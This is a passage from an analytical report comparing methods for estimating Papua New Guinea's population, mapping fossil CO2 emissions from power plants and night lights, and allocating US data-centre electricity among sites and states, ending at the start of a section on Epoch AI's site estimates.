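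Prime Minister James Marape called the 17 million figure "an assumption", according to The National's *Leaked report of PNG population an assumption, says Marape*. He said that he couldn't give an exact figure, that the statistical office thought the population was between 9 and 11 million, and that the government had set aside money for a census. The study was awkward for him because income per head is 45 per cent lower when the same national income is divided among 17 million people instead of 9.4 million. The Lowy Institute's *PNG needs census not more population estimates* mentions a government "gag order" on the study, and *Mapping the Unseen*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, states that the government suppressed it.

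The leaked study reportedly combined satellite modelling with housing data and household surveys. Census officials objected that outside the towns, a structure that looks like a house is not a reliable sign of a household, because a rural family might use separate structures for sleeping, cooking and storage. This objection is strong if the analysts multiplied the number of structures by an average household size, but much weaker if surveyors measured the number of people per visible structure in similar villages, because the extra buildings would then have lowered the average. The Lowy Institute raised the related worry that the household sizes might have come from the doubtful 2011 census, but outsiders could not check because the study was unpublished.

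### The revised estimate

Seven months later, UNFPA and Papua New Guinea's National Statistical Office released a much lower estimate, 11,781,559 people in 2021. WorldPop had calculated it, and this time the method was public. *Estimating small area population from health intervention campaign surveys and partially observed settlement data* (Nnanatu, Bonnie and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail.

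Most of the ground data came from a charity, Rotarians Against Malaria, which counts the people in each village before it hands out bed nets. Its counts for 2019 to 2021 covered 15,468 of the country's 32,100 census units. A 2021 listing of urban buildings and their residents covered 1,959 units, some of which the charity had also counted. Together the two sources covered 16,903 units, just over half, and left the researchers 15,197 to estimate.

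The satellite map missed buildings under trees. The project's poster, *Small area population estimation from health intervention campaign surveys and partially observed settlement data*, shows a place in the Middle Sepik where the malaria survey had counted 891 people but the map showed very little settlement. The researchers therefore used two models in succession. The first used 13 proxies, such as slope, rainfall and distance to roads, to predict how much building each census unit should contain. The second estimated the number of people per unit of predicted building. They multiplied the two to estimate the population.

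Without the first step, the estimates were higher in most provinces, as in the forest example above. Hidden buildings may therefore partly explain the leaked figure of 17 million. This is only a guess, because Nnanatu and colleagues do not discuss that figure in the main text of their paper.

The 95 per cent interval for Papua New Guinea's population is 11.64 to 12.03 million, far narrower than Nigeria's. Having counts for half of the census units justifies some of that confidence. But the second model treated the predicted amount of building as exact, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty in the correction for trees. Where the malaria survey and the urban listing covered the same census unit, their counts often differed, and the researchers averaged them. WorldPop's *Modelled Population Estimates for Papua New Guinea, version 1.0* (2023) warns that systematic biases "are most likely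 to remain".

The statistical office published the estimate on its website. It cautioned in *National Population Estimate 2021* that the figure did not replace a census, but also used the figure as the base for projections that reach 20 million people in 2045.

### The 2024 census

Papua New Guinea finally held its census in 2024. Counting ran from June to late October, finishing more than three months past the original deadline, according to RNZ's *Papua New Guinea's population surpasses 10 million, census data reveals* (2025). Prime Minister James Marape nevertheless called it the quickest and most efficient census in the country's history. The National Statistical Office's *2024 National Population Census Final Figures* (2025) gives the population as 10,185,363. UNFPA, which had backed both of the higher estimates, accepted this figure in *10 million Population confirmed for Papua New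 Guinea* (2025).

One way to compare the figures is to calculate how fast the population must have grown since the 2000 census for each to be right. The table includes two projections that use no satellite images, one by the National Research Institute in Port Moresby and the other by the geographers Mike Bourke and Bryant Allen in *Estimating the population of Papua New Guinea in 2020* (2023).

| Source of figure | Year it refers to | Population (millions) | Growth since 2000 (% a year) |
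|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 census | 2011 | 7.28 | 3.1 |
| Bourke and Allen | 2020 | 8.8–9.6 | 2.7–3.1 |
| Leaked UNFPA study | 2021 | 17 | 5.8 |
| Published WorldPop estimate | 2021 | 11.78 | 4.0 |
| National Research Institute | 2022 | 9.42 | 2.7 |
| 2024 census | 2024 | 10.19 | 2.8 |

The 17 million figure is almost certainly wrong. No country grows at 5.8 per cent a year for two decades through births alone, and Papua New Guinea has not had enough immigration to make up the difference. The figure could be right only if the 2000 census, usually considered the last reliable one, had missed a huge part of the population.

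The WorldPop estimate of 11.78 million is harder to rule out. At the growth rate between the last two censuses, the 2024 count implies about 9.4 million people in 2021, so the estimate is 25 per cent higher. If it is right, the census missed about one person in five. An undercount that large would be very bad, but perhaps not impossible in a country of remote villages where the count overran by months. The estimate would also require growth of 4 per cent a year, which is about the fastest that births alone have produced in any country. It was probably too high, and the true figure for 2021 may lie between 9.4 million and 11.78 million.

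The census fits the two projections well, but this is weaker support than it seems because both projections depend on earlier censuses. If enumerators failed to reach the same valleys in 2000 and 2024, the totals would be consistent but too low.

A better test may now be possible, because in November 2026 the statistical office released census figures for individual wards, the smallest areas in local government (Dumavi, 2026, *NSO Releases 2024 Provincial Census Figures Report*). Analysts could compare these with the malaria survey's counts of the same places, allowing for a few years' growth. If the two agree, the excess must come from the half of the country that WorldPop estimated without counts. If the malaria counts are much higher, either the census missed people or the villagers gave the charity inflated numbers, perhaps hoping for more bed nets. Surveyors could find out which by recounting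 a few dozen of the wards where the gap is widest.

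## National carbon emissions placed on power plants and night lights

Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are much more concentrated than population, so missing one source can cause a larger error than missing one village in a census. AI computing is similarly concentrated. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* (Couture et al., 2024) covers 1,042 power plants, about 3 per cent of the world's total, and estimates that they produce roughly 32 per cent of the CO2 from all plants that burn fuel.

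Emissions also have a usable control total. Governments record how much coal, oil and gas their countries burn, and the amount of CO2 released follows fairly directly from the type and amount of fuel. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes for the year. The exact locations of these emissions are harder to determine. Climate scientists need them because they estimate how much carbon forests and oceans absorb by subtracting fossil emissions from what they measure in the air. If a power station is mapped in the wrong place, its emissions can be mistaken for carbon released by a forest.

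### How ODIAC divides a national total

The Open-source Data Inventory for Anthropogenic CO2 (ODIAC) maps monthly fossil CO2 emissions over the world's land on a one-kilometre grid. Oda, Maksyutov and Andres (2018) describe how they made it in *The Open-source Data Inventory for Anthropogenic CO2, version 2016 (ODIAC2016)*.

Oda and colleagues began with national totals that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had calculated from United Nations fuel statistics. The uncertainty in these totals is 4 per cent for the United States and 17.5 per cent for China. They don't quite add up to the laboratory's global total, which is based on fuel production instead of consumption. ODIAC therefore multiplies every country's total by a common factor to make the sum match. Oda and colleagues accepted slightly less accurate national totals to get a more accurate global one, and the adjustment never changed a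 country's total by more than 2.5 per cent between 2000 and 2013.

The next step uses CARMA, a database of power plants with their coordinates and estimated emissions. ODIAC puts each plant's emissions in the square that contains its coordinates. It then subtracts the emissions of all the listed plants from the national total and divides the remainder, which comes mostly from factories, vehicles and homes, in proportion to how brightly each square shines at night:

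cell value = emissions of listed plants in the cell + (T − P) × (light in the cell ÷ light in the country)

Here T is the national total and P is the sum for the listed plants. The cells always add up to T, as volume preservation requires, however inaccurate the list of plants is.

Power plants are treated separately because their emissions don't match the brightness of the lights around them. A coal plant may stand in dark countryside and supply a city a hundred kilometres away, and a map based on light alone would place the plant's emissions in the city.

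ODIAC relies on night images from American weather satellites. The ordinary images are overexposed in city centres, so Oda and colleagues used a special version that still distinguishes bright areas from very bright ones. They removed the gas flares at oil fields, which would otherwise look like towns, and mapped the flares' emissions separately. Cement works should also be mapped as individual sites, but for lack of information ODIAC distributes their emissions according to the brightness of night lights.

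### Errors in the plant list and the light

CARMA's last version dates from 2012. ODIAC takes CARMA's plant emissions for 2007, projects them to other years, and assumes that every plant operated in all of those years. The 2015 map therefore still shows emissions from a plant that closed in 2009. If a plant opened in 2014, the map spreads its emissions across the country according to night lights.

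Some of CARMA's coordinates are also wrong. Oda and colleagues corrected locations before using them, but acknowledge that location errors remain a problem. These errors matter more when the grid squares are smaller. If a plant's coordinates are two kilometres off, a one-kilometre grid puts all of its emissions in the wrong square. On a grid of one-degree squares, which are about 110 kilometres wide at the equator, the same error usually makes no difference.

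When Oda and colleagues wrote, nobody had worked out the uncertainty of ODIAC's individual squares. They cite an estimate for an older grid, which distributes the same national totals among one-degree squares according to population. The uncertainty averaged 120 per cent for each square, but was only 8 per cent for the world total. ODIAC uses better proxies, but its squares are about ten thousand times smaller, so many of them are probably no more reliable than the older grid's.

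City totals are easier to check. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing a global high-resolution downscaled fossil fuel CO2 emission dataset*, a group that included Oda, compared ODIAC with local inventories for 14 cities and metropolitan areas. Researchers had compiled those inventories from records such as fuel sales, electricity bills and traffic surveys. Chen and colleagues adjusted them to leave out emissions from beyond the city boundary, such as those of distant power plants. ODIAC was within 10 per cent of the inventory for Shanghai and Delhi, and within 30 per cent for half of the cities. The largest differences were these:

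| City | Local inventory (million tonnes of CO2) | ODIAC compared with inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Cape Town | 6.1 | +148% |
| São Paulo | 10.6 | +43% |
| Beijing | 115.2 | +40% |
| Greater Toronto | 44.4 | −33% |
| Washington, D.C. | 6.8 | −42% |
| New York City | 43.1 | −45% |
| Manhattan | 7.4 | −62% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the high figures arise because industrial parks in developing countries emit a lot but are poorly lit, so ODIAC moves some of their emissions to brighter places nearby. They suspect that ODIAC assigns too little to home heating in North America, since a gas boiler in a basement adds nothing to the light outside. *Evaluating nighttime lights and population distribution as proxies*, a study of Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos, similarly describes light as an excellent proxy in rich countries but a doubtful one in poorer ones.

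But the inventories account for some of the differences. Those that rely on vehicle registrations may overstate traffic emissions in North America. The Manhattan figure is especially weak, because nobody had made an inventory of the borough and Chen and colleagues assumed that its residents emitted as much per head as other New Yorkers.

### Reading a plant's activity from its plume

Climate TRACE, a coalition of organisations that former US vice-president Al Gore co-founded in 2019, works in the other direction. It estimates the emissions of individual facilities and adds them up. In August 2026, Climate TRACE (2026) published release 5.10.0, which covers every month up to June 2026. The coalition's website lists about 2.8 million sources, from power stations to roads, and puts the world's greenhouse gas emissions for the first half of the year at 29.7 billion tonnes, 0.2 per cent more than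 a year earlier. (This figure includes methane and other gases, converted to the equivalent amount of CO2.)

A few satellites can measure the CO2 above a large power plant directly, but they seldom pass over one in clear weather. The largest such study that Couture and colleagues found had 106 measurements of 78 plants over four years. Their own method, developed for Climate TRACE, looks for white plumes of water vapour in ordinary satellite pictures, which don't show CO2 but are far more plentiful. Some plants have tall, curved cooling towers that give off vapour whenever the plant runs. Others have scrubbers, which wash sulphur out of the exhaust gas and leave it so damp that it forms a visible cloud above the chimney.

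The work starts with a list of plants, which Couture and colleagues compiled from several inventories, company websites and news reports. Someone checks in satellite images that there is a plant at the stated coordinates and that it looks like the right one, then marks every cooling tower and scrubber chimney. Machine-learning models examine these marked patches in pictures with a resolution of 3, 10 or 30 metres. For each picture, they estimate whether the plant was running and its capacity factor, the share of its maximum output that it was producing. Another model combines the results from many pictures into a 30-day average. The last step is arithmetic:

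annual emissions = maximum output × average capacity factor × hours in the year × CO2 per unit of electricity

A 1,000-megawatt coal plant with a capacity factor of 0.5 generates 4.38 million megawatt-hours a year. At one tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour, a round figure for coal, the plant emits about 4.4 million tonnes a year. Only the capacity factor comes from satellite images. The other numbers come from plant records and from averages for the fuel, technology and country.

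Couture and colleagues trained the models to relate plumes to output using plants in the United States, Europe and Australia that report their generation at least hourly, 74 with cooling towers and 99 with scrubbers. They tested the models on plants withheld from training, including some in India and Türkiye. For comparison, they assigned each plant the average capacity factor for its fuel and country, which requires no images.

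| Plants tested | Typical error in annual capacity factor, from plumes | Typical error, from national averages |
|---|---|---|
| India (50) | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| United States (78) | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Türkiye (8) | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Australia (7) | 0.20 | 0.18 |

For the coal plant above, an error of 0.14 would make the emissions estimate wrong by 1.2 million tonnes, or 28 per cent. That is accurate enough to tell a busy plant from a mostly idle one, but not to check whether an operator has under-reported by 10 per cent. The Indian result is the most encouraging because no Indian plant was in the training data. In Australia, estimates from the images were slightly less accurate than the national average, perhaps because the plants there run harder than most of those in the training data and the models tend to produce mid-range estimates.

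Relying on plumes can also make a plant seem to run less than it does. Scrubber plumes fade in hot, dry air. The satellites pass in mid-morning, so a plant that runs mainly in the evening will look idle. An operator who switches off a scrubber to save money removes the plume without reducing the CO2. At the four scrubber plants outside the training regions, three in Türkiye and one in India, the estimated capacity factor was too low by 0.25 on average, although four plants are too few to determine why.

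### The dispute over Climate TRACE

Most power plants have neither a suitable cooling tower nor a scrubber. For these, Climate TRACE multiplies each plant's maximum output by the national average capacity factor for its fuel, the same simple method that Couture and colleagues used for comparison. Most of Climate TRACE's plant estimates therefore depend on national statistics, even though it doesn't divide a declared national total.

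*Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and colleagues, 2024) compared both kinds of estimate with Vulcan, a detailed inventory of American CO2 emissions. Gurney leads Vulcan and owns equity in a company that distributes its data. Vulcan is still a strong benchmark for power plants, because it relies on government records of fuel use and on CO2 measurements taken in the chimneys.

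The comparison covered 1,791 matched plants for 2019. Only 65 had estimates based on images, and these differed from Vulcan's figures by just −1.1 per cent on average because the overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out. The standard deviation was 46 per cent, and only 28 of the 65 estimates were within 20 per cent of Vulcan's figure. The estimates for the other 1,726 plants, which were based on national averages, differed by −50 per cent on average, and fewer than one in ten were within 20 per cent.

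Gurney and colleagues calculate each percentage by dividing the difference by the average of the two estimates, so a plant at half of Vulcan's figure counts as −67 per cent, not −50. The totals differ by much less than the average plant does, because the worst relative errors were at small plants. In the study's sums, Climate TRACE was about 6 per cent below Vulcan for the plants with pictures and 13 per cent below for the rest.

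Gurney and colleagues attribute the differences to the national averages. Climate TRACE gave American gas plants a capacity factor of about 0.33, but the actual figure for nearly a third of them was about 0.02, because they run only when demand peaks. This flaw should make the estimates for those plants far too high, so it does not explain why the average difference was negative.

*Assessing the accuracy of the Climate Trace global vehicular and power plant*, the 2026 update by Gurney, Aslam and colleagues, found that newer power-plant data agreed better with Vulcan in some respects and worse in others. Gurney and colleagues still advise caution in using the data for local policy.

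A sharper dispute concerns road traffic, which Climate TRACE also estimates from satellite images. *Assessing the accuracy of the Climate Trace global vehicular CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and Dass, 2026) found that an early version put emissions in a typical American urban area at nearly twice Vulcan's figure. Climate TRACE then multiplied all its traffic estimates by 0.3255 to align them with national totals from EDGAR, a European emissions database. In the revised version, the average difference from Vulcan across 260 urban areas was −70 per cent. By the study's measure, this means that Climate TRACE had about half of Vulcan's emissions, though news reports described it as a 70 per cent underestimate.

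In Gizmodo's *This AI-Powered Carbon Emissions Database Has an Embarrassing Error, Study Claims*, Gavin McCormick, a co-founder of Climate TRACE, rejected the study's finding. He said that comparisons with official city data around the world had not shown such errors. He also said that the coalition's total for American roads in 2021 was 1.5 billion tonnes, close to the official 1.45 billion. He promised to examine the study and make any resulting improvements.

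Close agreement with the national total is a weak defence of Climate TRACE's traffic estimates, because Climate TRACE had scaled them to match national figures. The total can also be correct when the estimates are too low in cities and too high elsewhere. The comparison with city data would be a better answer if Climate TRACE published it in enough detail to check. Northern Arizona University's *Climate scientist finds large errors in Al Gore-founded Climate TRACE* quotes Gurney as saying that the data "significantly underestimate over half" of fossil CO2 emissions in American cities. That overstates the error for power plants, where the totals were only 6 and 13 per cent low. Both studies predate release 5.10.0, which may have changed some of the errors.

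### A missing plant and a misjudged plant

A list of the few facilities that dominate a total can leave some out or assign the wrong activity to those it includes. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year. Three power plants emit 20, 15 and 5 million tonnes, and everything else emits 60 million. The table shows how each mistake affects a map that divides a known total, as ODIAC does, and an estimate that adds up the sources. It assumes that the estimate is otherwise correct.

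| Mistake | Allocation: listed plants | Allocation: spread by light | Allocation: sum | Estimation: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| The 15-million-tonne plant is not on the list | 25 | 75 | 100 | 85 |
| The 20-million-tonne plant appears twice as active as it is | 60 | 40 | 100 | 120 |

The allocation gives the lit squares a quarter too much in one case and a third too little in the other. For AI computing, the corresponding mistakes are missing a data centre and crediting a known one with the wrong number of chips.

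Activity errors can cancel out, as they largely did for the 65 American plants with pictures, but every missing plant lowers the total. Missing plants are also harder to measure. Gurney and colleagues compared only plants that appeared in both datasets, so their percentages exclude any that Climate TRACE missed. Their figures imply that Climate TRACE listed about 2,200 American plants, while Vulcan had 14,258. Most of the extra plants are probably tiny, but the comparison can't confirm that.

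Analysts can correct activity errors by studying more plants that have meters. To find a missing plant, they have to search areas they haven't yet examined, and even a trusted national total may not alert them to it. In the example, the unlisted plant's 15 million tonnes are counted with the 60 million from everything else, as if they came from additional cars and boilers.

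## US data-centre electricity divided by floor area

Oda and colleagues could divide each country's carbon emissions among places because governments record how much fuel their countries burn. There is no equivalent record for American data centres. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) acknowledges that no source comprehensively measures their energy use, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Analysts therefore have to estimate the national total before they can divide it among buildings.

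### A national total from equipment shipments

The usual reference for American data-centre electricity use is an estimate from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The latest version, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), puts the 2024 figure at 192 terawatt-hours (TWh), excluding cryptocurrency mining. That is 4.7 per cent of the country's total, or an average draw of about 22 gigawatts.

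The estimate does not start from buildings. Smith and colleagues bought market researchers' figures for the servers and AI chips that manufacturers ship each year. They assumed an average working life, five years for AI servers, and calculated how many machines were still running: 30.9 million servers in 2024, of which 4.2 million had AI chips. Then

total electricity = sum over equipment types of (machines in use × average power × hours in the year × PUE)

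The average power allows for the time that machines spend idle or partly busy. The method is the same as estimating from footprints, but it counts servers instead of roofs, so an error in the average power carries directly into the total. The main projection for 2030, 649 TWh, assumes that servers answering users' requests run at 20 per cent of their capability on average and that idle AI servers draw 20 per cent of their rated power. If both figures are 30 per cent, the same machines use 782 TWh. Combining all the uncertainties gives a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

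The number of machines is also uncertain. Market researchers often calculate it by dividing estimated revenue from chip sales by a modelled price. Custom chips, such as those Google designs for itself, are especially hard to count because the companies that use them rarely disclose how many they have. These chips made up about 27 per cent of the seven million AI chips shipped in 2024. The shipment data included only a worldwide figure for them, and Smith and colleagues assigned all of them to the United States. Google rents out some of its chips in the Netherlands and Taiwan, so the US total is probably too high, but nobody has published data showing by how much.

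Still, a total built from shipments has one great advantage as a control total. It doesn't depend on anyone's list of buildings, so it stays the same if a mapmaker misses a data centre.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) estimates that data centres use 4 to 5 per cent of US electricity, which fits the laboratory's figure. But the Energy Institute, a professional body, puts their use at nearly 313 TWh for 2025 (McCarthy, 2026). Use would have had to grow by 63 per cent in a year to rise from 192 TWh to 313 TWh, whereas Smith and colleagues project growth of about 25 per cent a year to 2028. The laboratory and the Energy Institute probably disagree about how much electricity data centres were already using, or about what to count. Using the higher figure would allocate 63 per cent more electricity to every building, but each building's share of the total would stay the same.

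### Two equal buildings

Suppose two data centres have the same floor area and together draw 600 megawatts. Dividing the total in proportion to floor area assigns 300 megawatts to each. If one holds ordinary servers and the other holds AI servers with five times the power density, they actually draw 100 and 500 megawatts. The estimate is then three times the true figure for the ordinary building and three-fifths of it for the AI building, even though the total is correct.

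An analyst who doesn't know the total makes a less accurate estimate. If they apply the power density of ordinary servers to both buildings, they get 100 megawatts for each, or 200 for the pair, which is a third of the true figure.

Giving the AI building a weight of 5 corrects the allocation by restoring the split of 100 and 500. If someone has reported the AI building's power, the analyst can instead assign that amount first and divide only the remainder, as ODIAC does with power plants. Both methods require knowing which building holds the AI servers, and the analyst cannot tell this from floor area.

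A ratio of five is plausible. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress under rising* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI equipment uses up to six times as much power as conventional racks. Whole buildings usually differ by less, because they also contain corridors, offices and half-filled halls.

### Predicting capacity from floor area

In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) studied how floor area relates to power at hyperscale data centres, the very large ones run by companies such as cloud providers. They obtained a list of 675 sites from Baxtel, a data-centre information company, and matched the addresses to building outlines in OpenStreetMap. They then checked aerial photographs for large, uniform buildings with electrical equipment nearby. This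 left 403 sites with a known floor area, which had an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts, including cooling.

Baxtel listed a power capacity for 397 of them. Guidi and colleagues estimated the other six using gradient-boosted regression trees. Unlike a random forest, this method builds its trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. The model predicted capacity from floor area, climate type and the authority that balances supply and demand on the regional grid.

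They trained the model on 85 per cent of the sites with listed capacities and tested it on the remaining 15 per cent, about 60 sites. They also repeated the random split many times and tried withholding whole regions.

| Sites withheld from training | Variation in capacity explained (%) | Average error (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| A random 15%, single split | 81 | 8.1 |
| A random 15%, repeated splits | 49 | 10.4 |
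| Whole grid regions | 67 | 12.3 |
| Whole states | 61 | 11.8 |
| Whole climate categories | 28 | 13.5 |

The single split was lucky, and Guidi and colleagues call it only illustrative. The repeated splits are more representative, with an average error of about a quarter of the average site's capacity. Results were worst for climates missing from the training data, perhaps partly because withholding a large climate category removes much of that data.

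The model's true errors may be larger than these. Its targets are listed capacities, not meter readings, and Baxtel compiles its database from news reports, satellite images and contact with operators, among other sources. If Baxtel estimated some capacities from building size, the model would partly be reproducing Baxtel's assumption about how the two are related.

Floor area predicts an individual site's power poorly because power density varies so much between sites. The median was 1.56 kilowatts per square metre, and the middle half of the sites ranged from 1.11 to 2.14. Assigning the median to every site would overestimate power by at least 40 per cent for a quarter of them and underestimate it by at least 27 per cent for another quarter. Accounting for climate hardly improves the estimates, since the median density was between 1.54 and 1.60 in all three broad climate groups.

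News reports gave prominence to the study's national figure, 82 TWh a year for the 403 sites, but this figure is almost no test of the floor-area model. Without the six predicted sites it is 81 TWh. A much larger uncertainty comes from the step between capacity and consumption:

annual electricity = listed capacity × hours in the year × average load

Engineers size a site's electrical supply for the hottest days and for servers that the owner may add later, so the average load is well below capacity. Guidi and colleagues assumed it was 58 per cent of capacity. Their alternative assumptions, from 48 to 70 per cent, give totals from 68 to 99 TWh.

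They compare this range with about 120 TWh for all American hyperscale sites, a figure derived from the International Energy Agency's estimates, and conclude that their sample covers 56 to 82 per cent of the electricity. But the shortfall could come from sites missing from the list or from using a load factor that is too low, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

### Dividing electricity among states

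Chen and colleagues used the number of sites, an even simpler proxy than floor area. They projected the electricity use of six technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and divided the part used by older and non-AI sites among regions according to how many sites each company had there. For new AI sites, they used a language model's predictions of where the companies would build.

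The state averages published by Guidi and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the two proxies. The ten highest-emitting states in their data have 322 sites, which use an estimated 65.7 TWh. The table divides that sum first by number of sites and then by total floor area, and compares the results with the estimates from listed capacity.

| State | Sites | From listed capacity (TWh) | Divided by number of sites (TWh) | Divided by floor area (TWh) |
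|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 142 | 21.0 | 29.0 | 20.7 |
| Oregon | 56 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 10.4 |
| Ohio | 38 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| Iowa | 26 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| Texas | 22 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Nebraska | 8 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Arizona | 12 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Oklahoma | 8 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Illinois | 8 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Wyoming | 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Dividing US data-centre electricity among states in proportion to floor area puts about 5 per cent of it in the wrong state, compared with 13 per cent when the number of sites is used. Counting sites gives Virginia far too much because its data centres are smaller than average. Huang and colleagues also found that footprints worked better than building counts for dividing census totals, though by a smaller margin.

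Wyoming is the exception, because dividing by floor area gives it only a quarter of its electricity. Its two sites have the same average floor area as Virginia's but four times the average capacity. Dense and sparse buildings average out across Virginia's 142 sites, but two sites are too few for that. The Wyoming buildings may be unusually dense, or the listed capacity may be matched to the wrong floor area. If Baxtel listed the capacity of a whole campus and the address led to just one of its buildings, the calculated density would be several times too high.

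State shares also go out of date. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* describes capacity as still growing in the main markets but also appearing in other states, particularly for large AI training centres that need power and land. S&P Global (2026) forecasts growth of more than 50 per cent in both Ohio and Iowa in 2026, and 36 per cent in Texas, to 13.5 gigawatts. The sample that Guidi and colleagues used lists only about 0.9 gigawatts of capacity in Texas. Their sample ended in April 2025 and covered only hyperscale sites, but a gap this wide suggests that it also missed a good deal of Texan capacity.

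### Nine routes to a site's power

Floor area is one of several kinds of evidence about a site, and an analyst needs a rule for choosing among them. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, rank nine ways to determine a site's power and use the highest-ranked one for which they have data. They compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres worldwide from public web pages, including operators' websites, planning documents and grid records.

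The researchers gave the highest rank to reported IT power and site power that they could validate. They ranked estimates from the number of racks, the area of the server halls, the size of the building and partial information about racks next, followed by chip counts. They used ambiguous power figures, such as "100 megawatts" in a press release with no explanation of what it refers to, only as a last resort.

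Three of the formulas are simple multiplications, each giving IT power:

power from racks = number of racks × typical power per rack

power from space = area of server halls × power per unit of area

power from chips = number of AI chips × IT power per chip

For example, 1,000 racks at 10 kilowatts each need 10 megawatts. At 150 watts per square foot (about 1,600 watts per square metre), 5,000 square metres of server halls need about 8 megawatts. The formula for chips is the same as Epoch AI's, except that it leaves out power usage effectiveness (PUE).

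The order is fixed because analysts who instead took the largest of several estimates would tend to pick the most inflated one, and the errors would add up across thousands of sites. Chip counts rank low because Xie and colleagues wanted each site's total power, and a count of AI chips leaves out the other servers in the building. A reliable chip count would rank first if the goal were to estimate AI computing capacity.

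Ambiguous figures rank low because they can overstate the power available to IT equipment. If "100 megawatts" refers to the whole facility and the PUE is 1.3, the IT equipment gets only about 77 megawatts. The figure could also refer to a grid connection or a later phase of construction.

Xie and colleagues then converted power into annual electricity, with an allowance for buildings that were not yet full. If a site took three years to fill, they assigned it a third of its eventual load in the year it opened, two-thirds in the second year and all of it in the third. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power, a PUE of 1.3 and an average load of 60 per cent would use 0.23 TWh in its opening year and 0.68 TWh once full, although its roof would look the same throughout.

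To decide which sites were built for AI, they examined 451 candidates and found specific public evidence of AI equipment or purpose-built infrastructure at 181. They trained a model on those sites to recognise similar ones from features such as rack density, liquid cooling and total power. They classed sites with no evidence of AI as unresolved rather than as non-AI, and counted borderline sites only in part.

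They estimate that AI-oriented sites in the United States used 38.0 TWh in 2024, about a fifth of the laboratory's national total. The worldwide figure is 57.2 TWh, with a 90 per cent range of only 54.8 to 59.1. That range includes uncertainty about things like load and missing equipment data. But they treat directly observed power as exact and leave out uncertainty about which sites are used for AI, so the real uncertainty is wider. They also count mixed-use sites as AI-oriented, so the figure could overstate AI's own consumption.

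The AI sites are distributed differently from hyperscale sites in general. Of 9.2 gigawatts of AI-oriented capacity in the United States in 2024, Xie and colleagues place 1.9 in Texas, 1.8 in Virginia and 1.1 in Tennessee. Tennessee isn't among the ten states in the table above, and Virginia's hyperscale sites use more than four times as much electricity as those in Texas. Dividing a national total for AI by hyperscale floor area would therefore assign much of it to Virginia's older cloud data centres.

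### What official surveys can supply

EIA is preparing to replace some of these estimates with survey data. In March 2026, it launched voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies operating data centres (EIA, 2026). It planned to ask each company about at least one site, including the site's energy sources, electricity consumption and servers. EIA said in a letter that the pilots would show which questions produce good data for a mandatory survey.

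On 27 November, EIA proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872, for every data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of IT power. It expects about 1,400 responses a year and plans to begin in 2027. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the form still needs federal approval. Voltgrid News points out that EIA's notice does not state whether companies would have to respond. If they can decline, the survey will be least informative about owners who prefer to keep their capacity private.

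The survey would provide a control total from operators' reports, which researchers could compare with the laboratory's shipment-based estimate. A large difference would point to errors in the shipment data, the assumed power per server or the list of sites that received the form. If EIA also published state totals, researchers could properly test floor area as a basis for dividing electricity use. They would divide the national total among the states by floor area and compare the results with the published state totals, as Huang and colleagues did with tracts and block groups.

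The survey would not give outsiders ground truth for individual buildings, because EIA would publish only aggregate results. Even EIA's confidential records might not always show how much power each building uses. According to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), the survey also covers campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. If such a campus files a single form, EIA would learn that two buildings together draw 600 megawatts, but not that one draws 100 and the other 500.

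Utilities could supply some of the missing detail. 商傳媒 also reports that an act passed by Congress on 1 December requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, on which utilities report their sales. In the region run by PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, utilities will have to list customers that use 50 megawatts or more. Such a list would include most very large AI sites, but not chips spread among many smaller ones.

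Where little besides data centres is adding to electricity demand, an analyst can estimate the growth in their use from total electricity sales alone. In Oregon, data centres went from about 3 per cent of electricity use to about 23 per cent in a decade and accounted for 96 per cent of the growth in the state's power sales since 2020, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use to about* (2026). The method works less well where homes and factories are also using more power, and it misses electricity that data centres generate for themselves. Xie and colleagues expect on-site generation, mostly from gas, to supply 20 per cent of the electricity for American AI data centres by 2030.

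## Epoch AI's estimates of the largest AI data centres

Electricity sales and surveys can show how much power data centres use in a state, but rarely how much a single building uses. Epoch AI estimates the power use of individual AI data centres, mainly by measuring the equipment that removes their heat.

Heat is a better guide to a data centre's capacity than floor area. Epoch AI cites a blueprint in which one of the eight main buildings at Stargate Abilene, the OpenAI campus in Texas, covers 484,960 square feet (about 45,000 square metres). At the median power density that Guidi and colleagues found for hyperscale sites, a building of that size would have a capacity of 70 megawatts, but Epoch AI estimates 147. An owner can fit servers that use more power into the same building, but then has to install more cooling equipment, most of which goes outdoors.

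### Finding a site and recognising it

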